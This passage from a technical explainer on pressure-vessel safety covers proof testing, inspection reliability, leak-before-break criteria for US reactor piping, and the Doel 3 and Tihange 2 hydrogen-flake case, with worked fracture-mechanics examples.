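An ideal proof test has a much sharper cutoff. If the example vessel's toughness is exactly 40 MPa√m, the test at 10.4 MPa catches every long crack deeper than 9.4 mm, by breaking the vessel, and misses every shallower one. Scatter in toughness makes the cutoff more gradual. If the toughness is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 MPa√m, the test catches 26 per cent of cracks 12 mm deep, 61 per cent of those 16 mm deep, and all of those deeper than about 21 mm.

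The table compares the safe life after each method, before any life factor is applied. It assumes a single toughness value in each row and an inspection with a 90/95 flaw size of 6 mm. A toughness of 20 is about the lowest value for vessel steel.

| Toughness (MPa√m) | Deepest crack after the test | Critical depth in service | Life after the test | Life after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3 mm | 4.0 mm | 43,100 cycles | None |
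| 40 | 9.4 mm | 15.9 mm | 21,500 cycles | 45,000 cycles |
| 200 | 28 mm | 33 mm | 4,300 cycles | 67,000 cycles |

In the most brittle steel, a crack smaller than the 90/95 size can break the vessel, so inspection cannot guarantee any service life. An inspector would still find most cracks 4 mm deep, which lowers the risk. Below a toughness of about 32, the proof test rules out some cracks that are too small for inspection to find reliably.

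In the tough steel, the calculated life after inspection is about 16 times as long as the life after the test. Both lives are overestimated because the calculation keeps the shape factor constant. The error is worse for the life after the test, which is calculated from a starting crack more than halfway through the wall.

A proof test can also test welds that inspectors cannot reach because of a lining, a support or a complicated shape, since the pressure loads those welds too. According to AFGROW's *Demonstration of Initial Flaw Sizes Smaller Than Those Specified*, the US Air Force requires a manufacturer that wants to assume a smaller starting flaw than the standard one to justify it with either a 90/95 inspection trial or a proof test.

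NASA relied on proof tests to limit flaws in Apollo-era pressure vessels, but moved towards inspection for the Space Shuttle. Because the reusable Shuttle had to survive many flights, engineers had to rule out smaller flaws than a proof test could find (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)*).

### Trials on reactor steel

The largest early trials of ultrasonic inspection were the PISC programmes, organised by the European Commission and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The first found that procedures based on ASME's 1974 rules performed rather poorly on thick welded plates. For the second, 50 teams from 15 countries examined four thick steel assemblies containing 120 flaws, most of them imitations of service damage. The organisers then cut up the assemblies to check what flaws they actually contained, and Crutzen reports the results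 in *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test*.

Inspectors compare each echo with one from a standard reflector and ignore echoes below a set fraction of it, called the reporting level. Lowering this level from 50 to 20 per cent greatly improved detection. It also produces more indications to investigate, many of them harmless, so Crutzen suggests using the higher sensitivity only for the most important parts of the wall, such as the first 25 mm below the inner lining. Inspection gives no protection against a flaw that the inspector misses, or sees but does not report, and both possibilities came up later for the Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2.

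Smooth cracks with sharp edges, such as fatigue cracks, were the hardest to find. Inspectors did much better with slag and pores, which were the flaws in the usual calibration blocks. Setting up equipment correctly on such a block therefore gave a team no evidence that it could find a fatigue crack. Detection was also worse for flaws less than 10 mm high.

Flaws were harder to measure than to find. Teams tended to underestimate the size of smooth cracks at least 25 mm high near the lining, which are among the most dangerous. The best procedures gave nearly perfect results, and adding 3 to 6 mm to their measurements was enough to reject every flaw that should have been rejected. This correction was not enough for the ASME-type procedures, because they had missed some flaws altogether. The best procedures mostly needed highly qualified staff and several weeks to process the data.

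The trials took place in laboratories, with mostly artificial flaws and much manual scanning, so they do not give detection rates for a working reactor. Later results were better. *Nondestructive Evaluation*, from EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, analyses examinations in which ultrasonic inspectors had to find and measure known flaws in reactor vessel steel. It reports a chance above 99 per cent of correctly rejecting flaws in the size range that inspectors tend to underestimate.

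### NASA's standard flaw sizes

Testing every inspector on cracked specimens would be expensive, so NASA's standard 5009 lists flaw sizes that any certified inspector should reliably find with a given method. Many engineers believed that 95 per cent of inspectors could meet the 90/95 requirement at these sizes.

Parker and colleagues traced the sizes to a 1973 study by C. R. Bishop of Rockwell International, in which five to seven inspectors per method examined 420 fatigue cracks in aluminium plates. The study included no uncracked specimens, so it could not measure false alarms. Technicians had also chemically etched the metal first, which made the cracks easier to see.

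Bishop grouped cracks of very different sizes together in his statistics, so the easily found large cracks made inspectors look better at finding small ones. He also made a square-root error that raised the detectable crack area for dye penetrant from 2.6 to 6.2 square millimetres, which happens to be close to the 5.6 that Parker and colleagues got with modern statistics.

They then estimated how many inspectors would really meet the 90/95 requirement at the sizes in the standard:

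| Method | Standard surface crack (length × depth) | Inspectors expected to meet 90/95 |
|---|---|---|
| Dye penetrant | 3.8 × 1.9 mm | 95% |
| Dye penetrant | 6.4 × 0.6 mm | 51% |
| Eddy current | 2.5 × 1.3 mm | 85% |
| Eddy current | 5.1 × 0.5 mm | 17% |
| Ultrasonic | 3.3 × 1.7 mm | 42% |
| Ultrasonic | 7.6 × 0.8 mm | 45% |
| Radiography | 70% of the wall thickness deep | 50% |

An inspector who falls short of 90/95 may still find most of these cracks. The eddy current figures are especially uncertain because they come from only four inspectors, and Parker and colleagues say their method tends to give conservative estimates with so few. But they also left out one eddy current inspector and one penetrant inspector with much worse results than the others. The penetrant inspector's 90/95 crack area was nine times that of the next worst. Leaving out such inspectors makes the estimates more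 stable, but a real workforce may include them.

The radiography figure may be too high, since the standard did not require etching before an X-ray. Even if the figure is accurate, the standard radiography flaw would be 35 mm deep in the example vessel's 50 mm wall. That is deeper than both the 28 mm crack that could survive the proof test in tough steel and the 33 mm crack needed to break the vessel at its design pressure. Inspection is therefore better than proof testing in tough steel only if the inspection method is suitable.

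Parker and colleagues knew of no failure traced to the standard sizes. William Prosser, who led the work, says in NASA's *NDE Survey Examines the Origin of Detectable Flaw Sizes* (2022) that the values are still conservative, but less so than NASA had thought. The agency planned to describe the sizes differently in the next edition of its requirements, which it published as *Nondestructive Evaluation Requirements for Fracture-Critical Metallic Components* (2023). Modern equipment may do better than Bishop's, especially in ultrasonics, but Parker and colleagues found no later study as thorough as his to confirm this.

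### Thin-walled tubes

NASA and its contractors often use a proof test instead of inspection for thin aluminium and titanium tubes. Davis and colleagues' 2021 calculations for tubes 6 to 22 mm across, at pressures from 14 to 55 MPa, give little support for this practice where the flaws are short.

An aluminium tube 11.4 mm across with a wall 0.38 mm thick has a hoop stress of about 190 MPa at a pressure of 14 MPa, well below the roughly 290 MPa at which the wall would collapse. According to one calculation, the tube would pass the proof test with a semicircular flaw 99 per cent of the way through the wall, leaving less than 0.004 mm of metal. Further pressure cycles could then drive the flaw through the wall and cause a leak. The calculation has not been checked in the laboratory, which matters most for the deepest flaws because metal that thin might burst in a real test.

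Some flaws were ten times as long as a semicircular flaw of the same depth. Even among these, only one aluminium case fractured when the flaw went halfway through the wall, and four fractured when it went 69 per cent of the way through.

Replacing the test with a standard inspection would not solve the problem. According to Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size*, NASA's detectable sizes for cracks partway through a wall apply only to walls thicker than 1.27 mm for eddy current inspection and 1.91 mm for penetrant inspection. These tubes are less than a third as thick, so inspectors would have to demonstrate what they can find in them.

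### Inspecting before, during and after the test

An inspection before the test can find a crack while the owner can still repair it. This matters most for brittle vessels, which may shatter during the test if the crack is not repaired.

An inspection after the test may find cracks that were undetectable before. The load stretches the metal at the crack tip and can leave a tightly closed crack slightly open, so that dye can enter it. In 1969, penetrant inspections after proof testing found cracks in six engine combustor cases for the C-5 transport aircraft. Inspectors could not detect these cracks before the test. Chell and colleagues report this and a similar experience with ultrasonic inspection of welds for the Space Shuttle's external tank. A high proof factor does not seem necessary to open the cracks, so engineers can use a lower pressure and do less damage if opening cracks is the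 main purpose of the test. The inspection can also find cracks that grew during the test.

Testers can listen for cracks while the pressure rises. When a crack grows or its faces rub together, the metal releases a small burst of sound, called acoustic emission. Testers can locate the source by comparing when the sound reaches different sensors on the vessel wall. If sound travels through the steel at 5 km per second and reaches one sensor 0.1 milliseconds before another, the source is half a metre closer to the first. A few sensors can cover a whole vessel, so testers don't need to know in advance where to look. If the bursts become more frequent, a crack may be about to spread rapidly, and the testers can lower the pressure.

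Engineers first used acoustic emission in proof tests around 1965. The method cannot measure a crack's size or direction, and harmless sources such as pumps and yielding welds also make noise, so inspectors usually have to check the source of the noise with another method. Acoustic emission may also miss a crack that stays still and quiet under the test load.

### What two checks give together

Suppose 1,000 vessels in a batch of 100,000 have a crack that will eventually break them in service, so the chance that a vessel is dangerous before any check is 1 in 100. An inspection detects 90 per cent of these cracks, a proof test detects 80 per cent, and sound vessels always pass both.

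After the inspection alone, 100 cracked vessels remain among 99,100, or 1 in 991. If the test catches the cracks that the inspector missed at the same rate as other cracks, it removes 80 of these vessels and leaves 20 among 99,020, or about 1 in 5,000. By Bayes' rule, passing the inspection multiplies the odds of a dangerous crack by 0.1, and passing the test multiplies them by 0.2.

This multiplication works only if the two methods miss cracks independently. Suppose instead that 800 of the cracks are deep and 200 are shallow:

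| Cracks | Missed by inspection | Missed by the test | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 deep | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (10%) | 2 |
| 200 shallow | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) | 48 |
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 50 |

The overall detection rates have not changed, but 50 dangerous vessels now pass both checks instead of 20, because shallow cracks are hard for both methods to detect. In the worst case, all 100 dangerous vessels that the inspector missed would also pass the test.

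Compression can also hide a crack from both methods, because it presses the crack faces together, making the crack harder to see, and offsets part of the test load. Other flaws are difficult for only one method. A rounded cavity can survive a high pressure but shows up well with ultrasound. An inspector may miss a smooth, sharp crack, but such a crack breaks a brittle vessel more easily. Two methods that miss different flaws can therefore leave fewer dangerous ones than a more accurate method followed by another that misses the same flaws.

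### Reliability-based damage tolerance

Engineers can extend this calculation to the whole life of a part. In *Reliability-Based Damage Tolerance Framework for Achieving Highly Reusable Launch Systems*, Shimizu, Goyal and colleagues from the Aerospace Corporation, NASA and the US Space Force propose calculating the chance of failure, rather than assuming a 90/95 flaw and average material properties and then applying a life factor of four. They start from the flaws that parts actually contain, then simulate which flaws the inspectors find and how the rest grow.

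Inspectors can estimate the total number of flaws, including those they missed, by dividing the number found by the probability of detection. If they find five flaws of a size they detect only 10 per cent of the time, there were probably about 50, and about 45 are still in the parts. When the probability is this low, a small error in it changes the estimate a great deal.

*Proposed Reliability-Based Damage Tolerance Guidelines for Space Systems*, a later paper by Shimizu, Goyal and colleagues, suggests rules for using the method. For a standard inspection, analysts may assume that inspectors find 90 per cent of flaws above the standard flaw size and none below it. Given the reanalysis, 90 per cent may be too high for some inspection methods. The proposed rules also drop the life factor of four if the analysis includes the full spread of material properties.

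The guidelines also warn against treating related properties as independent. Suppose low strength, low toughness and fast crack growth each affect 5 per cent of a metal's batches. All three would occur together in 1 batch in 8,000 if they were independent, but could do so in 1 in 20 if the same manufacturing fault causes them all.

The method could justify longer lives for reusable rockets where flaws are rare. NASA's engineering safety centre has also examined whether similar calculations could justify dropping some inspections of simple wrought parts, according to ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware*. But rocket makers build few copies of each part, so they have little evidence about rare flaws. The guidelines suggest inspecting 70 parts to show that a process such as casting or fusion welding seldom produces flaws. Even if all 70 are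 clean, up to about 3 per cent of parts could still have a flaw the inspection would find, at 90 per cent confidence. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the maker would have to inspect 230 parts and find no flaws.

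## Relying on a leak as warning before rupture

A crack can survive the proof test and also be missed by an inspector. If it later grows through the wall, the contents start to escape, and the operators may have time to shut the vessel down. Leak-before-break is the argument that a crack will penetrate the wall and leak detectably before it is long enough to cause a rupture. *Application of Leak-Before-Break to Small Diameter Stainless Steel Piping in PWRs* (2021) summarises the traditional version for reactor pipes, in which flaws grow mainly through the wall rather than along it, and operators detect the leak long before the crack reaches its critical length.

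To show that a vessel would leak noticeably before rupturing, an engineer assumes a crack through the full thickness of the wall and calculates how long it must be to leak at a rate the operators would notice. The engineer then calculates the critical length, at which the crack would spread rapidly under the most severe load, and requires it to exceed the leaking length by a set margin.

### Whether the example vessel would leak first

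For a crack through a wide, flat wall, Y is 1 and the dimension that matters is c, half the crack's length:

K = σ√(πc)

At the example vessel's design stress of 160 MPa, the critical crack half-length is about 20 mm if the toughness is 40 MPa√m and about 500 mm if it is 200 MPa√m.

A semicircular crack that has just come through the 50 mm wall has a half-length of 50 mm. In the brittle vessel, this is more than twice the critical half-length, so the vessel may burst without leaking. By the earlier calculation for surface cracks, the vessel would break when the crack was only 39 mm deep. In the tough vessel, 50 mm is a tenth of the critical half-length, so the crack leaks and stays where it is.

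The flat-wall formula is too optimistic for a cylinder. Pressure pushes the edges of a lengthwise crack outward, and this bulging opens the tips further. A common correction multiplies K by

√(1 + 1.61c²/(rt))

where r is the radius and t the wall thickness. Bulging hardly affects a short crack, so the brittle vessel's critical half-length only falls from 19.9 to 19.6 mm. In the tough vessel it falls from about 500 to 208 mm, and yielding at the crack tips would take off roughly another 10 mm. With bulging included, the steel needs a toughness of at least 66 MPa√m for a semicircular crack to leak before the vessel breaks.

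The crack must also leak enough for operators to notice. American pressurised water reactors have an operating limit on leakage of 1 US gallon (3.8 litres) a minute, and regulators want the assumed crack to leak ten times as much as operators can detect. In the example vessel, a crack with a half-length of 56 mm opens by about 0.18 mm at its middle, leaving a hole of 16 square millimetres. Cold water at 8 MPa would flow through a smooth hole that size at 120 litres a minute. Friction against the rough crack faces might cut this to a third, or about 38 litres a minute.

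| | Toughness 40 MPa√m | Toughness 200 MPa√m |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest long surface crack that passes the proof test | 9.4 mm | 28 mm |
| Critical half-length of a through-wall crack, flat wall | 20 mm | 500 mm |
| The same, with bulging | 20 mm | 208 mm |
| Half-length that leaks 38 litres a minute | 56 mm | 56 mm |
| Critical length ÷ leaking length | 0.35 | 3.7 |

Tougher steel therefore makes the proof test a weaker check on flaws but makes a warning leak possible. A tough vessel can pass the test with deep cracks, but it can also hold together while a crack leaks. The brittle vessel would give no warning leak, because even a leak of 3.8 litres a minute would need a crack with a half-length of about 22 mm, which the vessel could not survive.

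In the tough vessel, a surface crack longer than about 416 mm already exceeds the critical length when it breaks through the wall, so the vessel ruptures at once, without a warning leak. Such a crack could be close to 28 mm deep and still pass the proof test, so only inspection can find it in time.

The warning also disappears if the steel loses toughness because of cold or a change in the metal. At Romeoville, where hydrogen had embrittled the steel, the leak gave only about fifteen minutes' warning.

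### The rules for American reactor pipes

If a high-pressure pipe snaps, its loose ends whip about and the escaping jet can wreck nearby equipment, so reactor designers traditionally fitted heavy restraints and barriers. Scott, Olson and Wilkowski recount that in the mid-1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to accept leak-before-break arguments for large, high-quality pipes. If the NRC agrees that a rupture is extremely unlikely, the owner may remove the restraints but must still provide the emergency cooling and containment building that a large break would require.

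The NRC published a draft of its criteria in 1987. The version in its Standard Review Plan, section 3.6.3, is NRC's *Leak-Before-Break Evaluation Procedures* (2007), which sets three margins:

- Under normal loads, the assumed crack must leak at ten times the smallest rate the plant can detect, unless the owner can justify a lower factor.
- Under normal loads plus the strongest earthquake the plant must be able to shut down safely after, the critical crack must be at least twice as long as the leaking crack.
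- The leaking crack must stay stable at 1.4 times those combined loads. This factor drops to 1 if the engineer adds up the sizes of all the loads without letting opposing ones cancel.

The factor of ten is large because particles can plug a crack, leak predictions are uncertain, and instruments and people can be wrong. Calculating the leak under normal loads and the rupture under earthquake loads is also cautious, since a crack under lighter loads opens less and has to be longer to leak the same amount.

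With pressure as the only load, the tough version of the example vessel would meet all three margins. Its critical crack is 3.7 times as long as the leaking crack, and at 1.4 times the design stress the leaking crack has a K of about 99 MPa√m, half the toughness. The brittle version fails the length margin even without an earthquake load.

The margins don't protect against other kinds of failure, so the NRC first excludes pipes that are prone to certain kinds of damage. One is water hammer, a pressure surge caused by moving water suddenly stopping, which could break a pipe whose crack is still too short to leak. Another is creep, which owners can rule out by keeping ferritic steel below 371 °C and austenitic stainless steel below 427 °C. Erosion and corrosion are also included because they can thin a pipe over a wide area until it bursts without a crack. The NRC also excludes pipes with a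 history of fatigue cracking and requires the metal to stay tough at all operating temperatures. The owner must also show that nothing outside the pipe, such as a failed support or a flying piece of machinery, is likely to break it.

Stress corrosion is also an excluded mechanism. It can start at many places around a weld, and if the cracks join, they form the kind of long surface crack that ruptures without leaking first. The NRC has no separate criterion for long surface cracks, so it guards against them by excluding the mechanisms that produce them.

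### Stress corrosion in pipes already approved

From 2000 onward, plants found stress corrosion cracks in pipe systems that the NRC had already approved for leak-before-break. The cracks were in welds made of nickel alloys 82 and 182, which join different metals, such as a steel vessel nozzle and a stainless steel pipe. As *Analysis of Empirical Probability of Detection Data for Dissimilar Metal Welds* points out, the standard criteria do not allow leak-before-break assessment of pipes with active stress corrosion cracking, so the approvals no longer had a valid basis.

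These cracks also follow a winding path through the metal, which slows the leak. If a crack in the example vessel leaked half as much for its size, it would need to be about 150 mm long instead of 112 mm to leak 38 litres a minute, and the ratio of critical to leaking length would drop from 3.7 to 2.8. EPRI recalculated the leaking crack sizes at such welds to allow for the shape of the cracks and compared the resulting margins with the guidelines.

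The NRC and EPRI also developed a computer code called xLPR, for "extremely low probability of rupture". In each run, the code draws values for uncertain quantities such as stress and crack growth rate, then simulates one weld through decades of service, during which cracks may start, grow, leak and lead to rupture. Analysts repeat this about 100,000 times and count how often each outcome occurs. In *Probabilistic Leak-Before-Break Evaluations of Pressurized-Water Reactor Piping Systems* (2021), Sallaberry, Kurth and colleagues applied the code to a range of pipes. The NRC concluded that all of them still met its requirement despite the stress corrosion.

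NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2026) gives simulation results for the main coolant pipes. For the weld at the reactor vessel's outlet nozzle, about one run in 1,000 ended in rupture within 80 years if nobody inspected the weld or noticed a leak. When the analysts assumed that the plant would detect a leak of 1 gallon a minute, none of the base cases ended in rupture.

The absence of ruptures in 100,000 runs is strong evidence, but only about the model. If the runs were a simple random sample, the true chance of rupture could still be up to about 3 in 100,000 per weld over 80 years, at 95 per cent confidence. The result also depends heavily on how rarely cracks start. When the analysts started the simulation with a crack already in the outlet nozzle weld, the chance of rupture without leak detection or inspection rose almost a thousandfold. EPRI fitted its crack initiation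 model to experience in real plants, which helps, but those records would not include a new cause of cracking.

EPRI also calculated how much warning a leak would give. The outlet nozzle weld developed a large break in 27,000 runs. EPRI was 95 per cent confident that, in at least 95 per cent of such cases, a detectable leak would come 19 months before the break. The shortest time from leak to rupture in the base cases was 14 months, which is ample time to shut down a reactor.

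In a test of extreme assumptions, two runs gave no warning before rupture, both for a steam generator nozzle whose weld had no protective layer against stress corrosion. The NRC still accepted the overall result because regular inspections should find cracks as deep as those in the two runs, and only one American plant still has an unprotected weld of this type.

An earthquake may also break a damaged pipe before anyone can respond to a leak. The NRC considered studies of 15 plants with the greatest earthquake risk relative to their design. The highest estimates per million years were about 9 direct failures of the main pipes and 12 failures caused by collapsing supports. The NRC considers the second figure too high because it counts every support failure as a complete pipe break.

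The leak-before-break argument is weaker for small pipes. A crack that leaks 10 gallons a minute takes up much more of a small pipe's circumference than of a large one's, so less metal remains to hold the pipe together. EPRI's *Application of xLPR to Small Diameter Piping Nozzles* reports that analysts could not dismiss rupture from a surface crack at welds with stress corrosion. This undermines the usual method, which starts with a crack already through the wall.

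### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

In its April 2026 evaluation, the NRC still described the margin of 2 on crack length and a leak ten times the detection limit as the standard requirements. But it also accepted the xLPR results as evidence for a new purpose. Some plants want to keep fuel in the reactor longer, but that fuel could break up and scatter if a large pipe burst. EPRI's strategy is to show that a burst in the main pipes is too unlikely to need considering. The NRC was still reviewing the rest of that strategy, which would extend leak-before-break from pipe restraints to the analysis of reactor accidents.

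Other proposals would change how plants prepare for large breaks. NRC's *Treatment of Certain Loss-of-Coolant Accident Locations as Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents* (2025), draft guidance released for comment in November 2025, would let agency staff exclude some break locations from the accidents a plant must be designed for. NRC's *Plant-Specific Applicability of the Transition Break Size* (2026), a draft guide from July 2026, supports a voluntary rule that would do the same for breaks above a certain size. Owners could then use more realistic assumptions about emergency cooling for those breaks, but they would have to show that their leak detection is adequate and inspect a sample of welds for new kinds of damage.

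On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a much wider revision, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It would let plants depart from the General Design Criteria, which include the provision on leak-before-break, without applying for an exemption. The revision was still a proposal on 11 September, when gHale (2026) described it in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

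The Idaho National Laboratory's *DEGB Technical Assessment* (2026) puts the chance of a large pipe breaking completely in two far below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The largest sets of operating data, from the United States and France, total 7,385 reactor-years. Even if no such break occurred in that time, the record alone would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 2,500 per reactor-year. The much lower estimate depends on fracture calculations and on the assumption that they include every important way a pipe can fail.

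### Davis-Besse

Leak-before-break also assumes that people respond to the leak. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel head that closes the top of the reactor vessel. A nickel-alloy nozzle in the head had cracked from stress corrosion and leaked water containing boric acid. The acid had eaten through about 170 mm of steel, leaving a stainless steel lining less than 10 mm thick to hold back water at about 15 MPa.

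The leak had left visible signs for years. Boric acid had built up on the head, and workers had not removed all of it during earlier shutdowns. Rust-coloured material clogged the air monitors' filters, and boric acid fouled the building's air coolers. The staff changed the filters and cleaned the coolers but did not trace the material to its source.

The leak at Davis-Besse stayed well below the limit of 1 gallon a minute, so it did not force the plant to shut down. At even a tenth of that limit, about 200,000 litres would escape in a year. For a crack in a pipe, engineers compare the length at which it leaks with the length at which the pipe breaks, and the months the crack takes to grow from one to the other are a safety margin. At Davis-Besse, the escaping water damaged the vessel during those months. The NRC had approved leak-before-break for pipes, not for vessel heads, so the event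 did not disprove an approved calculation. But it showed that a leak can be visible for years without anyone treating it as a warning.

The NRC set up a task force to draw lessons from the event. *Barrier Integrity Research Program*, by Kupperman, Sheen and colleagues, reviewed experiments and models that relate crack size to leak rate as part of the response. EPRI found that most plants had improved their leak detection and were tracking and acting on leaks below 1 gallon a minute. Acting sooner gives operators more time to respond before the acid causes further corrosion, but they also have to investigate more leaks that turn out to be harmless.

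### Leak-before-burst in spacecraft

Aerospace engineers call the same idea leak-before-burst. Thin walls make it easier to achieve because a crack comes through the wall while it is still short. Suppose a titanium tank has a wall 2 mm thick, a stress of 600 MPa and a toughness of 62 MPa√m, the value Guy and colleagues reported for one titanium alloy. By the flat-wall formula, the critical half-length is 3.4 mm. A semicircular crack comes through with a half-length of 2 mm, so the tank leaks. A crack 20 mm long, ten times the wall thickness, has a half-length of 10 mm, so the tank bursts.

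Whether the crack keeps growing after the leak starts depends on the tank's contents. K at the 2 mm crack is about 48 MPa√m, just below the threshold of about 51 at which nitrogen tetroxide makes cracks grow under steady load. With methanol the threshold is below 16, so the leaking crack would keep growing until the tank burst, unless the pressure fell first. A sealed gas tank loses pressure as it leaks, which lowers K and can stop the crack, but a regulator that keeps the pressure constant prevents this.

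NASA therefore has a stricter category, non-hazardous leak-before-burst. A vessel qualifies only if the leak would not endanger the crew or the spacecraft and the vessel can leak down to zero pressure without further pressure cycles. A vessel that might be repressurised, or that carries large external loads after it starts leaking, does not qualify, because its crack could still grow to the critical length. Insulation can also hide or block a leak.

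A tank of toxic or flammable propellant can fail this standard even if it would never burst. The calculation for metal does not apply to the load-bearing fibres of a composite vessel, which can break suddenly without any leak.

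## Doel 3 and Tihange 2: judging reactor vessels with thousands of flaws

A nuclear plant has emergency systems for a burst pipe but not for a burst reactor vessel. Safety studies do not cover vessel failure, according to *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2013), a note from Belgium's Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC). The operator therefore has to show that the vessel will not break. This became difficult at the Belgian reactors Doel 3 and Tihange 2 in 2012, when inspectors found thousands of flaws in vessels that had been in service for about thirty years.

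### What the inspectors found

Doel 3 and Tihange 2, both run by Electrabel, joined the grid in 1982 and 1983 with vessels of identical design. In June 2012, inspectors examined the Doel 3 vessel with a type of ultrasonic inspection new to Belgium, looking for cracks just under the stainless steel lining, a fault known from the French plant at Tricastin. They found none, but they recorded several thousand flaws in the steel itself, mostly in the core shells, the two forged rings around the nuclear fuel. A second inspection in July covered the whole thickness of the wall and found more of the same flaws deeper in. In September, inspectors found similar flaws in Tihange 2, though fewer. Electrabel kept both reactors shut down.

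The flaws lay nearly parallel to the wall's surface. They were typically 10 to 15 mm across, and most were in the inner half of the wall, according to FANC's *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015), the regulator's final evaluation. The first 100 mm of Doel 3's lower core shell contained an average of 2.1 flaws per litre of steel, and 25.8 per litre in the densest part. Electrabel's *Safety Case Report Addendum* (2013) gives these densities and an average distance of 20 mm between a flaw and its nearest neighbour.

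Electrabel concluded that the flaws were hydrogen flakes formed during manufacture. Molten steel absorbs hydrogen, and the solid metal can hold less of it as it cools. The excess collects at tiny inclusions and splits the metal around them, most easily in bands where carbon and impurities became concentrated as the ingot solidified. The flaws had the flat, elliptical shape of such flakes and lay where engineers expected those bands to be. The rings with more flakes also differed from the others in ingot size and in sulphur and hydrogen content. An international board of experts agreed that manufacture was the most likely origin (FANC, 2013). To be certain, engineers would have had to cut samples from the vessels, which would have made the vessels unusable.

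The manufacturing records did not support this explanation. The flakes should have been detectable when the vessels were made, but the final inspection reports did not mention any. Magnetic testing, one of the methods used at the time, could not have found them. It detects cracks because they disturb a magnetic field along the surface, and a flake parallel to the surface hardly disturbs it. That does not explain why nobody reported the flakes from ultrasonic inspection. The inspectors may have missed them or seen them and left them out, and FANC could not tell which from the files.

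### Why a pressure test hardly loads a flake

Belgium applies ASME's nuclear rules, which require a new reactor vessel to pass a hydrostatic test at 1.25 times its design pressure. If the flakes date from manufacture, both vessels passed that test with thousands of flaws in their walls.

The orientation of the flakes explains how. Hoop stress pulls along the wall, so it opens a crack that cuts across the wall but not one that lies parallel to it. If a flake is tilted by an angle θ from the wall surface, the part of the hoop stress σ that pulls its faces apart is

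σ sin²θ

The table shows this for a disc-shaped flake 15 mm across in the example vessel, at the test stress of 208 MPa. For a disc-shaped crack inside the wall, Y is about 0.64.

| Tilt from the wall surface | Stress pulling the faces apart | Stress intensity K |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 MPa | 0 MPa√m |
| 5° | 2 MPa | 0.2 MPa√m |
| 15° | 14 MPa | 1.4 MPa√m |
| 45° | 104 MPa | 10 MPa√m |
| 90° | 208 MPa | 20 MPa√m |

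Electrabel expected no flake in the reactor vessels to tilt by more than 15 degrees. The hoop stress also acts to slide the faces of a tilted flake past each other, producing a stress intensity factor K of about 6 MPa√m at 15 degrees. Even so, the flake is far from the point where it would spread in steel with a toughness of 40 MPa√m.

The pressure also squeezes the wall from the inside. Near the inner surface of the example vessel, this compression outweighs the pull of the hoop stress on any flake tilted less than about 12 degrees. Raising the test pressure would not change this, because both stresses rise in proportion to it. The calculation of the largest surviving flaw assumes a crack that the hoop stress pulls open, so it sets no useful limit on flake size.

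Engineers were more worried about thermal shock. If a large pipe broke, cold water from the emergency pumps would put the inner surface of the hot vessel into tension, where neutrons from the fuel had embrittled the steel most. This tension acts mainly along the wall, so it also puts little load on a flake, but it would occur when the steel was cold and least tough.

### The pressure test of 2013

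FANC nevertheless required a new pressure test before the reactors could restart. The test was meant to show that the vessels held no unexpected condition, though FANC did not expect it to prove Electrabel's calculations right. The vessels would pass only if the instruments recorded no crack starting or growing.

According to the regulator's evaluation of May 2013 (FANC, 2013), the pressure reached 17.7 MPa at Doel 3 and 17.8 MPa at Tihange 2, more than 10 per cent above the highest pressure in the preceding operating cycles. Sensors for acoustic emission, the sound of growing cracks, detected no source in the most serious category. Mistras, an outside consultancy, agreed with this reading. Inspectors then repeated the ultrasonic examination of both core shells at Doel 3 and the upper one at Tihange 2. The number, size and echo strength of the flaws matched the 2012 results.

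The test could have exposed a large crack across the wall that the inspectors had missed. Flakes at slightly different depths might also have joined up into a stepped crack, which the hoop stress would pull open. But the margin was small. For a crack across the wall in steel of constant toughness, a test 10 per cent above the service pressure guarantees only that the critical depth at service pressure is 1.21 times the depth of the largest crack left after the test.

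The test showed much less about single flakes. A flake that the pressure hardly loads will make no sound, even if a cold shock could make it propagate. The steel was also presumably warm and tough, because the operating limits allowed full pressure only at about 140 to 150 °C. The sensors could locate a sound only to within a sixth of the vessel's circumference, anywhere between the nozzles and the bottom head, so they could not have matched a noise to a particular flake.

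FANC approved the restart in May 2013, and both reactors were running again in June. Because of the risk of thermal shock, FANC also required Electrabel to inspect a vessel again before restarting the reactor if the emergency system ever injected water while the reactor was producing power.

### Unexpected results in 2014

FANC had left some questions open until the next refuelling, and two of the answers undermined the case for the restart. Both came from tests on VB395, a forged shell for a French steam generator. Its maker had rejected the shell in 2012 because it was full of hydrogen flakes. Electrabel could not cut up the reactor vessels, so it used VB395 as a substitute.

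In February 2014, Electrabel compared ultrasonic measurements of flakes in a block of VB395 with their true sizes after cutting the block open. The 2012 procedure had undersized a significant number of them. Electrabel corrected the sizing method, lowered the reporting thresholds and fitted a more sensitive probe for the layer nearest the inner surface. Inspectors then recorded about 18,000 flaws in the two vessels, about 60 per cent more than in 2012. Some also looked much larger, because the new procedure merged flaws that were close together.

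The second result, in March, concerned embrittlement. Engineers track it with a reference temperature, which marks the change from brittle to tough behaviour and rises as the steel absorbs neutrons. In the 2012 safety case, Electrabel had added 50 °C to the predicted value to allow for the flakes. FANC accepted this margin as conservative in 2013, based on tests of steel that had never been irradiated. Researchers then exposed specimens of VB395 in a Belgian research reactor to a neutron dose equal to more than 40 years of service. The specimens became far more brittle than the formula predicted, even with the extra margin. Electrabel shut both reactors down earlier than planned.

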